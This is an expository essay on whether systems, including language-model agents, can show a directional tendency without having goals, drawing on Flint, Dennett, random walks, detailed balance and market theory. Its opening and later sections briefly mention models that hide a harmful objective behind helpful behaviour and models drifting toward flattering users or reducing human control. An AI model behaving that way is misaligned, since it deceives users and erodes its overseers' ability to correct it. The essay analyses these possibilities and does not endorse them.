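# Can an AI system have a directional tendency without having goals?

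## What counts as a tendency, a goal and an agent

A system has a directional tendency when some measurable quantity in it moves one way, systematically and repeatably, whatever the cause. A ball released on the side of a valley has one, because it rolls down and comes to rest at the bottom. If a robot were programmed to bring the ball to the bottom, the ball would end up in the same place. Most people would say that the robot has a goal and the ball on its own does not, though nobody could distinguish the two cases using only the ball's starting and final positions. Whether an AI system can have a directional tendency without a goal depends on what it takes to have a goal, and philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have given conflicting answers.

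The question matters for AI because good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with a harmful internal objective may still look helpful. A model might also move steadily towards more flattery of its users, or less human control over its actions, without any such objective, in which case a search for hidden goals would find nothing.

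A represented objective is an internal state that stands for an outcome and that the system uses to choose actions that bring about that outcome. The robot's stored position for the valley floor is an example. A system is goal-directed when it selects actions because of the outcome they lead to, so its behaviour changes when the route to the outcome changes. If a wall blocks the slope, the robot lifts the ball over it, whereas a ball rolling on its own stops at the wall. An agent is a system that is goal-directed across a range of circumstances.

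Drift here means the movement that a directional tendency produces over time. Genetic drift is nearly the opposite, a random change in how common a gene variant is, with no preferred direction. A tendency is value-relevant when its direction makes things better or worse for people. A tendency toward more flattery does this, but a slow change in average sentence length mostly does not.

### Flint's optimizing systems

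*The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay by AI alignment researcher Alex Flint, describes the ball and the robot in the same terms. Flint considers the whole physical system, with ball, valley and robot taken together, and sets aside the question of who or what does the optimizing. The system's configuration space is the set of all arrangements it could be in. An optimizing system tends to move from any starting point in a large region of this space, called the basin of attraction, into a small target set inside that basin, even when something disturbs it on the way. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems call such a target set an attractor, and Flint acknowledges that the two ideas are very close.

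A short program for finding the square root of two illustrates the parts. It starts with a guess and repeatedly moves it a little way down the slope of the function (x² − 2)², which is smallest where x² = 2. The slope is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of 0.05 each new guess is x − 0.2x(x² − 2). From a first guess of 1, the program goes to 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, and gets closer and closer to 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 2 partway through, the next step brings it back to 1.2, and it approaches 1.414 again. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote one of its values while it was running.

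Flint includes every number that the computer can store in this basin, which is too broad. From −1 the same rule goes to minus the square root of two, from 0 it never moves, and from 10 it overshoots further at every step. But Flint's general point still holds, and these exceptions illustrate that every basin has an edge beyond which the tendency disappears.

Flint then compares optimizing systems on three measures. Robustness is the range and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. Duality is how cleanly the system splits into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it works on. Retargetability depends on how small a change would make the system move just as reliably to a different end state.

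| System | Optimizing system? | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | Recovers from a push, but would not roll if it were a cube | None | Very low: no tiny change sends it elsewhere |
| Tree | Yes | Outlives the loss of leaves, branches, even the trunk | None | Middling: needs the same genetic change in all its cells at once |
| Robot with ball and valley | Yes | Gets the ball past barriers, but a cut wire can stop the robot | High | High: a few altered memory cells |
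| Moving billiard balls | No | None: shift one ball and they come to rest in a different pattern | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Satellite in orbit | No | None: a nudge leaves it in a new orbit | Does not arise | Does not arise |

The robot can overcome obstacles that gravity never could, but many microscopic faults would now wreck the system. One such fault, a flipped sign in the right line of code, would make the robot carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest, just as reliably. Flint suspects that changes like this, which alter the destination but not the reliability, point towards what people mean by an agent.

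Flint first says that the satellite is not an optimizing system, but later in the essay uses it as an example of a limit cycle, a loop-shaped attractor. The first claim is right, because a simple orbit doesn't draw nearby paths back onto itself as a limit cycle does.

The tree is the hard case. Flint imagines one sealed in with soil and air, in a space 100 metres on each side. From a seed, a sapling or a stump, the system moves towards a tree as large as the transport of sugar up and down a trunk allows. What happens to the tree affects which branches it ends up with, but it resumes growing. Nobody can identify a part that directs this growth. Natural selection produced the tree, but it does not drive the growth of this particular one. The DNA is a better candidate, but every cell has a copy, and no copy does anything without the cell's machinery. Flint therefore counts the tree as an optimizing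 system but, unlike the robot, not as a goal-directed agent.

That verdict is less certain than the description it rests on. Flint gives no explicit test for when an optimizing system counts as an agent, and one reader objected that a tree could lack a separate steering part and still be an agent, since it presumably has to model its surroundings to some extent. In *Teleology* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Tugby says that the snake plants and thermostats in his home are arguably goal-directed, and that the water cycle might be too. A tree might also count as goal-directed, since it can grow a new trunk after losing the old one and so reach the same result by another route.

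### Does everything that settles count?

Readers of Flint's essay soon raised the example of a metal bar, whose temperature evens out whether it is heated at one end or in the middle. The bar has a small target set (uniform temperature), a huge basin of starting states that lead there, and robustness to disturbance, so it seems to qualify as an optimizing system. By the same reasoning, any closed physical system is an optimizing system for entropy, which is roughly disorder.

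Flint had concluded that the universe as a whole is not an optimizer, or is at most an extremely weak one. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum entropy, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin. The reader with the metal bar replied that this depends on what one counts. The target is enormous if one counts microscopic arrangements of particles, but it is a single uniform state if one counts large-scale states, such as patterns of temperature. By the second count, which is as consistent with physics as the first, the universe would be an extremely powerful but very slow optimizer.

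Other readers objected more strongly to the definition's dependence on how a system is described. Adding enough dummy variables that reset to zero at every step makes any system's basin as large as you like, while the target stays the same size. A satellite in low orbit loses speed to the thin air, so relative to the target "wreckage on the ground" it behaves exactly like the ball in the valley. If it has thrusters that hold its orbit, they are either part of the optimizing system or a disturbance to it, depending on the chosen target. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues similarly that an observer must choose where a thing's boundary lies and which variables count as causes before calling it an agent, and that nearly every candidate allows several plausible choices.

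A reviewer commenting later under *The ground of optimization* objects that its definition is simply the textbook notion of an attractor and leaves out the interesting part. The reviewer proposes that agency is optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that requirement, the reviewer points out, "optimization risks" would include pandemics and runaway global warming alongside AI, although they need very different remedies.

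The research group Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting class among them. Its wiki page *Defining optimization* states that optimization has no accepted formal definition. Flint replies that optimization comes in degrees, with the ball and the metal bar near the bottom of the scale. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) instead treats optimization as a local fall in entropy. For example, a chess player steers the game from many possible mid-game positions into the few in which the opponent's king is trapped. An isolated metal bar would then not count, because its entropy rises as its temperature evens out. The ball would still count, because the energy it loses goes into the valley as heat. Applying this approach still requires someone to choose which variables to be uncertain about.

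The dependence on description is less of a problem for directional tendencies than for agents. A tendency is always a tendency of some quantity, which we can name before looking, such as the share of a model's answers that agree with the user. Whether that share rises is then a question of fact, and the dummy variables don't matter. But naming the quantity in advance doesn't settle whether the model is trying to raise it. Philosophers met the same problem in the twentieth century with the "cybernetic" theory, an attempt to define goals purely by how a system would respond to disturbance. Tugby (2024, *Ratio*) finds it difficult to state such a theory without counterexamples, circularity or triviality.

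### Three meanings of "having a goal"

Someone who asks whether a system has a goal may be asking about its internal workings, the best way to predict its behavior, or its history.

On the causal reading, a goal is a represented objective that produces the behaviour. In the *Intentions* section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky notes that a person who knew nothing of gravity might think a rolling ball had the goal of moving down, but the intention would exist only in the watcher's mind. He raises the same doubt about Builder, a block-stacker that rebuilds its tower whenever someone knocks it over. Builder looks purposeful until one learns that it only keeps finding blocks and placing them on other blocks.

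It is hard to identify a goal by looking inside a system, partly because many different mechanisms can produce the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is searching for cheese whether or not anything in its brain represents cheese. They cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, and conclude that the animals need no explicit representation of the goal to reach it. An internal search over actions is not a reliable sign of a goal either. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah notes that many people pursue goals without having one built into the brain, while a program that searches for actions beginning with the letter A hardly has a goal.

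The predictive reading comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

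Dennett thinks the strategy works on people, clams and chess computers, and to some extent on thermostats and lightning. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room. One could describe it as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilized world and therefore keeping still, but this adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Similarly, saying that the rolling ball "wants to be at the bottom" adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity and the slope.

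Dennett holds that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it then works is an objective matter, so goals are not just a convenience for the observer. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares. Rajcic and Søgaard, by contrast, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Dennett's view of the thermostat can also be disputed. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* would keep talk of wanting for behaviour that has no single mechanical explanation. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many cues, and only "it wants food" ties them together. A thermostat fails this test because a single mechanism explains everything it does.

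Shah sharpens the predictive test by comparing two programs that play noughts and crosses. One looks up each move in a table and the other works out the best move from the rules, but they play identically. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the program that calculates still plays perfectly, while the one with the table loses to almost anybody. On this view, a system has a goal only if attributing that goal to it predicts what it does in circumstances it has not met before.

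On the historical reading, a system's goal is the effect for which a selection process favoured it. Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, without implying that the heart intends to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, substantially revised February 2026), one family of accounts grounds such claims wholly in natural selection, without appealing to psychology. Some of these accounts are backward-looking and base a trait's function on the effects that helped earlier organisms with the trait survive and reproduce, while others are forward-looking and base it on what the trait is now disposed to do.

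These readings give different results even for ordinary things. A tree has no obvious internal state that represents a full-grown tree. The intentional stance still applies to it to some extent, as when Dennett advises growers in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. Natural selection favoured the tree's ancestors for growing as they did, which is enough on the historical reading.

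The two readings differ in the same way over a language model that agrees with its users more often than the facts warrant. On the causal reading, the model can have this tendency without a goal, because its weights may make agreeable words more likely without any internal state that represents a pleased user. On the predictive reading, the answer depends on how flexible the behaviour is. If the model stopped giving praise when it met a user who distrusts praise, "it wants approval" would predict more than "it writes agreeable text". *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, for someone who takes Dennett's criterion seriously, that usefulness is at least good evidence of real agency. If the model praised everyone alike, saying that it wants approval would add no predictive power, as with the lectern.

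On the historical reading, a model's goals are whatever its training selected for. If human raters gave flattering answers higher marks, the model has flattery as a goal, however crude the mechanism, but if flattery was a by-product of something else the raters rewarded, the model has the tendency without the goal. Conversely, a model asked to find a cheap flight may represent that objective even though nothing in its training selected for it.

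## How a process can have a direction without an objective

A process can move steadily one way because its individual steps are biased, because a boundary blocks movement the other way, because it runs downhill on a landscape of states, or because it circulates. None of these mechanisms requires any part of the process to represent where it is going. The resulting trends can look alike, so identifying the cause of one requires examining the arithmetic of the process.

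### Biased steps

A counter starts at zero and moves one unit at a time, up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49. Each step adds 0.02 on average, so the average position after n steps is 0.02n. Individual runs vary randomly around that average. MathWorld's *1-Dimensional Random Walk* gives the variance of the number of upward steps as npq, where p and q are the probabilities of going up and down. The position is twice the number of upward steps minus n, so its variance is 4npq, or 0.9996n, and its standard deviation is almost exactly √n.

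| Steps | Average position | Standard deviation | Average ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 |

After 100 steps the bias is hard to see, and about 38% of runs are below zero. After 10,000 steps only about 2% are, and after a million steps, a run below zero is practically impossible. The bias at each step stays the same, but the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps while the scatter grows only with its square root, so any bias, however small, eventually outweighs the scatter.

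This counter has a directional tendency, but it is not an optimizing system in Flint's sense because it has no target set and does not recover from disturbances. If someone moves it down by 500, it continues at the same average rate and stays 500 lower than it would have been.

Coin flipping has a bias of almost exactly this size. In 2007 Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery published a physical model of a hand-tossed coin. The coin wobbles in the air, which keeps its starting side facing up for slightly more of the flight, so the model predicted that it would land on that side about 51% of the time. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction with 350,757 flips by 48 people using 44 kinds of coin. The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%. If each of those landings counts as a step up and every other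 landing as a step down, the walk ends 5,401 steps above its start, about nine standard deviations above the average for an unbiased process.

The same flips had no detectable bias towards heads, which came up 50.0% of the time. The same-side bias varied from person to person, with individual rates from just under 49% to 60%. It shrank as people practised, perhaps because their flips became less wobbly.

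### A boundary on one side

Now suppose the counter is equally likely to go up or down, except at zero, where its next step is always up. Its average position still rises. The counter's height behaves exactly like an unbiased random walk's distance from its starting point. MathWorld gives the average of that distance after n steps as about √(2n/π) for large n. After 10,000 steps, the average is about 80.

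The average height of about 80 comes entirely from steps taken at the floor. A step taken above the floor adds nothing on average, because up and down are equally likely, while a step from the floor always adds one. The average height therefore equals the average number of times the counter has left the floor. Over 10,000 steps that happens about 80 times, which is fewer than 1% of the steps.

At first, the floor raises the average faster than the 0.51 bias does. After 100 steps, the counter with the floor averages 8 and the biased one averages 2. Both averages are near 32 after about 1,600 steps. After a million steps, the counter with the floor averages about 800 and the biased one 20,000. A single before-and-after measurement could therefore fit either explanation.

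Steps taken well away from the floor are more informative. A biased counter goes up on 51% of those steps, while an unbiased counter with a floor goes up on only half. The spread of results also differs. If many unbiased counters run above the same floor, low positions remain the most common however long they run, and the average rises because a minority climb very far above it. Palaeontologists call this kind of rise in the fossil record a passive trend.

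### Descent of a potential function

A potential function assigns a number to each state such that the process tends to move to states with lower numbers. Height is a potential function for the ball in the valley, and (x² − 2)² is one for the square-root program in Flint's essay. When the first guess is 1, the function's value falls from 1 to 0.31, then 0.048, then 0.004 over the first three steps.

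If the number falls at every step until the process comes to rest, mathematicians call it a Lyapunov function. Such a function can prove that a process settles without anyone having to calculate its path. The proof applies only where the number falls. It doesn't cover a first guess of 10 in the square-root program, for example, because the program then jumps to −186, where the function's value is far higher.

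Random processes sometimes step uphill, so they need a looser idea. Take a process with three states, A, B and C, that moves at each tick of a clock with the following probabilities and otherwise stays where it is:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |

In the long run this process spends 4/7 of its time in A, 2/7 in B and 1/7 in C. Moves from A to B then occur at a rate of 4/7 × 0.2 per tick, and moves from B to A at 2/7 × 0.4, which is the same. The other two pairs of states balance as well. Physicists call this condition detailed balance and write it as

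π(f)P(g|f) = π(g)P(f|g)

Here f and g are any two states, P(g|f) is the probability of moving to g from f, and π(f) is the share of time that the process spends in f in the long run. (This π has nothing to do with the number in the formula for the floor.)

Detailed balance guarantees a potential function. If we define V(f) as −ln π(f), the equation becomes

ln[P(g|f) / P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g)

The logarithm of the forward rate divided by the backward rate is therefore the drop in potential. In the example, B has a higher potential than A by ln 2, or 0.69, and C has a higher potential than B by the same amount.

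This leads to a test for a potential that doesn't require knowing π. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the three logarithms are −ln 2, −ln 2 and 2 ln 2, which add up to zero. This is true of any loop in a process with a potential, because the rises and falls in potential cancel when the process returns to its starting state. Conversely, if the logarithms add up to zero round every loop, the process has a potential.

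A process with detailed balance can have a direction because every move is as common as its reverse only once the process has settled. If we start many copies of the example in state C, they will move towards A on average until 4/7 of them are there. Even then, each copy keeps making occasional moves uphill, so V is a potential function but not a Lyapunov function.

The biased counter also has a potential, because its states lie on a straight line, which contains no loops. The potential falls by ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, for every unit the counter rises. It has no minimum, so the counter never settles.

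### Circulation without a potential

A process can also move around a ring of three states, A, B and C. At each tick it moves to the next state with probability 0.4, moves back to the previous one with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays put. The log ratio of forward to backward probability is ln 2 for each step, so the sum around the loop is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. No potential can produce that sum, because each state would need a lower potential than the one before it, and after a full lap A would need a lower potential than itself.

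The process spends a third of its time in each state, but it makes a net 0.2 forward moves per tick, or about 67 laps in every thousand ticks. No quantity that depends only on the current state keeps falling. The directional tendency is in the number of laps, which an observer has to count because the current state doesn't record it.

*Probability currents as principal characteristics in the statistical mechanics* derives the general rule that a settled process can have lasting flows only if its rates violate detailed balance. *Mimicking Nonequilibrium Steady States with Stochastic Pumps* (2015) shows that these flows must also form at least one loop. A process with detailed balance can have flows while it is still settling, but they never form a complete loop.

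According to *Macroscopically-observable probability currents in finite populations* (2013), circulation is the most likely outcome when a system has two or more dimensions and is defined by rules for how it moves rather than by an energy function. A language model is defined by rules of this kind, the probabilities for what comes next, so there is no general reason to expect it to have a potential.

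Molecular motors, proteins such as kinesin and myosin, can move reliably in one direction without representing their destination. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (Gnesotto, Mura and colleagues, 2017) describes how these motors pass through a repeating cycle of shapes. The breakdown of ATP, the cell's fuel, drives the cycle mostly one way, which moves the motor in one direction. In a simple model, the motor steps right at rate k₊ and left at the lower rate k₋, so after time t it has moved (k₊ − k₋)t steps to the right on average. Real motors sometimes stall or step backwards. A given level of reliability requires a minimum amount of energy, and halving the relative uncertainty in the distance travelled quadruples that minimum.

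### Measuring detailed balance in language-model agents

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, tested whether the outputs of language models follow a potential. They treated each complete answer as one state and ignored the individual words of the model's reasoning. In the first task, they gave the model a word whose letters add up to 100, where A counts as 1 and Z as 26, such as ATTITUDE or EXCELLENT, and asked it for another. Each prompt contained only one such word, so the probabilities for the next word depended only on the current one.

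The researchers collected 20,000 generations from each of three models released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 distinct valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 nano produced 645. (One of Claude's five appears in the published list as PROBLEM, which adds up to 81, so the list contains at least one slip.)

Claude's answers had a very strong direction. All 3,500 answers to the prompt PERSONAL were ATTITUDE, while only 31 of 3,542 answers to the prompt ATTITUDE were PERSONAL. The forward rate is about 114 times the backward rate, and the natural logarithm of 114 is 4.7, so PERSONAL's potential is 4.7 higher than ATTITUDE's.

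To check whether this depended on the starting words, the researchers ran ten-step chains from 100 starting points, including nonsense strings such as TTTTT. With Gemini, 99 of the chains reached ATTITUDE, usually at the first step. With Claude, 89 reached it, after an average of 2.3 steps. But Gemini did not stay at ATTITUDE, which made up 54% of its valid answers, while DISCIPLINE made up the other 46%.

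Claude's results show a direction but can't be used to test detailed balance. Every pair of words that the model moved between in both directions included ATTITUDE. The pairs therefore form a star with no loops, and some potential will fit any set of rates on a star. Testing detailed balance requires a model that moves among more words, as GPT-5 nano did. In its word task results, Song and colleagues found 140 triplets of words with moves in both directions between every pair. The log ratios around these loops added up to roughly zero, within the measurement error.

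The second task used an agent that searches for a formula to fit a set of data. Each state was a formula, and several language models took turns proposing a new formula after seeing an existing one. The researchers chose the existing formulas almost uniformly at random, so the agent's usual preference for good formulas did not create the direction. They recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas.

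For both tasks they then estimated the potential of all the states together by finding the potential that gives the lowest total penalty across transitions. The penalty is small for a downhill transition and grows exponentially for an uphill one. If detailed balance holds, differences in this potential should match the measured log ratios. The correlation (r) between them was 0.92 for the formula agent and 0.77 for GPT-5 nano's words.

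In the formula agent, 69.56% of frequent transitions (those with a probability above 0.05 from their starting formula) went to a lower potential. A process with no direction would give about half, so the tendency is clear, but about three in ten of even these transitions went to a higher potential.

A correlation of 0.77 or 0.92 is hard to interpret on its own, because the researchers tested the potential on the same data they fitted it to. They therefore calculated two comparison values for each task. They got the lower value by sending each state's transitions to random destinations, which destroys any detailed balance, and refitting the potential. They got the upper value by simulating the same amount of data from a process that obeys detailed balance exactly.

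| Agent | Pairs of states tested | r | r with random destinations | r with detailed balance imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting, several models | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Letters sum to 100, GPT-5 nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5 | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits sum to 15, Qwen2.5 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Letter sum divisible by 10, Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
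| Meaningless number strings, GPT-5 nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Meaningless number strings, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are controls. In these, the model predicted the next integer in a random string, and a program used that prediction to seed a new random string. The states had no meaning that the model could use, and detailed balance failed, so the method does not produce detailed balance automatically.

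The formula agent provides the strongest evidence. Its correlation is close to the upper comparison value, and another 620 triplets of formulas passed the loop test. The correlation fell somewhat, to 0.82, when the researchers kept only the formulas with the most data. The word tasks are less convincing because the result for five-letter words is well below its upper comparison value, and the results for two of the other tasks are based on only 15 and 7 pairs.

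The method also leaves out most of the data, because a log ratio needs moves in both directions. In GPT-5 nano's word data, 8,805 pairs had moves in only one direction, and only 329 pairs were tested. For the formula agent, the figures were 18,935 and 1,317. A strong one-way flow would be the clearest violation of detailed balance, and it could easily be among the excluded pairs. Song and colleagues checked the one-way pairs separately and found most of them compatible with the fitted potential, but most of those pairs have only one observed move, which rules out very little.

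Even if transitions between whole answers obey detailed balance, the process within an answer may not. Gnesotto and colleagues warn that a system can obey detailed balance in the variables being tracked while violating it in others. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) examines language on a finer scale, using GPT-2, an early language model, to compare the probability of a text with that of the same text in reverse order. When only the order of the sentences was reversed, the difference was larger for texts that told a causal sequence of events than for texts with sentences in arbitrary order. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) argues that this difference should not be interpreted as physical irreversibility, because reversing a finished text does not reverse the process that produced it.

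### Did the models learn a potential function?

Song and colleagues suggest that language models may generate answers by implicitly learning potential functions, rather than sets of rules and strategies. They think different kinds of models and prompts may share these functions. These ideas go beyond what they measured. They acknowledge that an ordinary language model has no explicit energy function, so an observer has to reconstruct one from the model's outputs. They also don't explain how training would produce the potential.

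A much simpler mechanism would give the same result. A model could ignore the word in its prompt and always answer ATTITUDE with probability 0.5, TURKEY with probability 0.1, and other words with fixed probabilities of their own. Moves from TURKEY to ATTITUDE would then be five times as likely as moves back. Each log ratio would be the difference between two words' log probabilities, so the log ratios around any loop would sum to exactly zero.

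The model could also be more likely to give answers that resemble the prompt. Detailed balance would still hold, provided that resemblance is symmetric. A tendency to give certain answers often, combined with a tendency to give answers similar to the prompt, would therefore be enough to create a potential, even if the model didn't store or consult one. The correlations and loop sums would be the same if it did.

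One of the researchers' checks fits this simpler account. They calculated a second potential for GPT-5 nano's words using only each word's long-run frequency. After they averaged the words in groups, this potential correlated at 0.97 with the fitted one. A word with low potential is therefore, roughly, a word the model gives often. Saying that the model "seeks low potential" would add little to that, just as it adds nothing to say that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is.

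Physics gives a more general reason not to treat a potential as a goal. Any system in thermal equilibrium obeys detailed balance and has a potential. This includes the air in a sealed jar, which is slightly denser at the bottom. Some of the more goal-like processes in biology, however, break detailed balance. Gnesotto and colleagues discuss the sensory system of the bacterium *E. coli*, which returns to a fixed level of activity after the surrounding chemicals change. The feedback loop it needs to do this breaks detailed balance and uses energy. But molecular motors also break detailed balance, and they don't regulate anything, so whether a system obeys detailed balance doesn't show whether it has a goal.

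The strength of a tendency doesn't show whether a process has an objective either. Song and colleagues calculate what would happen if an agent asked the model for several candidates and accepted an answer only when at least n of them agreed. When the individual probabilities are small, this raises the ratio of forward to backward rates to the nth power. If three of five candidates had to agree, a preference of 2 to 1 would become about 8 to 1. The agent would move towards the same words much more reliably, even though only a rule for counting votes had been added.

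The experiments also don't show a direction arising without any goals, because the researchers gave both agents a task. A model that looks for a word adding up to 100 may well represent that requirement internally. But the task didn't favour ATTITUDE over any other valid word, and once Claude reached ATTITUDE, the tendency made it worse at the task. Of its 3,542 attempts to find a different word from there, 3,480 failed because it either repeated ATTITUDE or gave a word with the wrong total.

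When the formula agent started from a poor formula, moves to a lower potential also tended to improve the fit to the data. Once the formulas were good, the models no longer tended to move in the direction that would improve the formulas further. The potential therefore did not just reflect the objective that the researchers had assigned.

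## Markets: direction produced by exchange and competition

Traders who each consider only their own holdings can still move a market in a predictable direction. Voluntary trade tends towards a Pareto-optimal state, in which no further trade could make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. The traders don't need to aim for this state or know when they have reached it.

### How trade reaches a stopping point

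Suppose Alice and Bob each hold 30 peppers and 30 mushrooms. Alice's utility, a number that is higher for holdings she likes better, is ln p + ½ ln m for p peppers and m mushrooms. Bob's is ½ ln p + ln m, so he cares relatively more about mushrooms. In a small trade, Alice would give at most p/(2m) peppers for each extra mushroom, which is the utility a mushroom adds, 1/(2m), divided by the utility a pepper adds, 1/p. Bob would give at most 2p/m. At the start these limits are half a pepper and two peppers, so both gain if Alice trades mushrooms to Bob for one pepper each.

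| Mushrooms sold | Alice holds | Bob holds | Alice's limit (peppers) | Bob's limit (peppers) | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 p, 30 m | 30 p, 30 m | 0.50 | 2.00 | 5.102 |
| 5 | 35 p, 25 m | 25 p, 35 m | 0.70 | 1.43 | 5.165 |
| 10 | 40 p, 20 m | 20 p, 40 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.187 |
| 11 | 41 p, 19 m | 19 p, 41 m | 1.08 | 0.93 | 5.186 |

They stop after ten mushrooms, because selling an eleventh would leave both slightly worse off. Up to that point, every trade raises the sum of their utilities, so the negative of that sum works as a potential function. Neither trader calculates the sum or needs to know the other's utility.

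This process has many possible stopping points. If Bob bargained harder, Alice might give up 11 mushrooms for only 9 peppers and end with 39 peppers and 19 mushrooms. She would still be better off than at the start, and she and Bob would have almost nothing left to gain from further trade. The traders' preferences and the starting stock determine the possible stopping points, and bargaining determines which one they reach.

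In an old forum discussion, *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, one commenter cites the theorem that ideal traders reach a Pareto-optimal state. The commenter concedes that real markets fall far short of its assumptions, but thinks they still produce something that isn't a simple property of any one trader. Another commenter would apply the word "optimization" only to processes that someone can retarget, and doubts that water flowing downhill qualifies. A market would pass this test, since a tax on mushrooms would reliably make trade stop at different holdings. But an opponent replies that water can also find the low point of almost any surface someone builds, so the test may not distinguish markets from flowing water.

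### Why a market has no utility function of its own

Economists often simplify a model by replacing all the consumers with one "representative agent" whose choices match their combined demand. This works at every distribution of wealth only if everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way. Suppose Alice spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers and Bob spends one-third of his. Moving wealth from Alice to Bob then reduces the demand for peppers, even if prices and total wealth stay the same.

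AI alignment researcher Nate Soares published a stylised dialogue with fellow researcher John Wentworth about what this implies for agency. Their example, with its figures corrected, uses the same two utility functions and a price of 3 peppers per mushroom. At that price, Alice is content when she has six times as many peppers as mushrooms, and Bob when he has one and a half times as many. An outsider offers 20,000 peppers for 5,000 mushrooms. One trader holds nearly all the goods, so whether the market accepts the offer depends on which trader that is.

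| Holder | Before | After | Change in holder's utility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 120,000 p, 20,000 m | 140,000 p, 15,000 m | +0.010 | Accepted |
| Bob | 30,000 p, 20,000 m | 50,000 p, 15,000 m | −0.032 | Refused |

The outsider offers 4 peppers per mushroom, which is above the going rate, so either trader would sell a few. But the deal takes a quarter of the stock. Bob cares more about mushrooms, and he loses more by selling the last ones than he gains by selling the first.

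Someone who saw only the price and the number of mushrooms could not predict the answer. But the total number of peppers also differs between the two cases, so a utility function for the whole market might still explain both. To rule that out, suppose the holder has 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms in both cases, and the outsider offers 3,000 peppers for 1,000 mushrooms. The trade would raise Alice's utility by 0.023 if she were the holder, but lower Bob's by 0.027 if he were. Since the totals and the offer are the same but only Alice would accept, no utility function of the totals can describe this market.

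In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a much more general result. They studied excess demand, the amount of each good that people want to hold minus the amount that exists, in an economy where every person maximises a utility function. These assumptions guarantee little more than that total excess demand changes continuously with prices, stays the same if all prices double, and has a total value of zero across all goods. As long as no price is close to zero, any function with these properties is the excess demand of some economy of perfectly rational people. Individual rationality therefore gives almost no guarantee that the market as a whole will behave like a rational individual.

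### Prices that never settle

If excess demand can take almost any form, prices that respond to it need not settle. In *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, Scarf (1960) constructed a market with three traders and three goods in which prices cycle forever. Trader 1 owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. Trader 2 owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and trader 3 owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. Each price rises at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good.

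For good 1, with prices p₁, p₂ and p₃, the excess demand is

z₁ = p₃/(p₁ + p₃) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

The first term is the amount that trader 3 wants to buy, and the second is the amount that trader 1 wants to sell. Putting both over a common denominator gives

z₁ = p₁(p₃ − p₂) / [(p₁ + p₂)(p₁ + p₃)]

The price of good 1 therefore rises whenever good 3 costs more than good 2. By the same reasoning, the price of good 2 rises when good 1 costs more than good 3, and the price of good 3 rises when good 2 costs more than good 1.

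Suppose the prices of goods 1, 2 and 3 start at 1, 1 and 2. Trader 3 is rich because good 3 is expensive, and spends some of that wealth on good 1, whose price rises. When the prices reach 2, 1 and 1, trader 1 is rich and pushes up the price of good 2. The prices then pass through 1, 2 and 1 before returning to their starting values.

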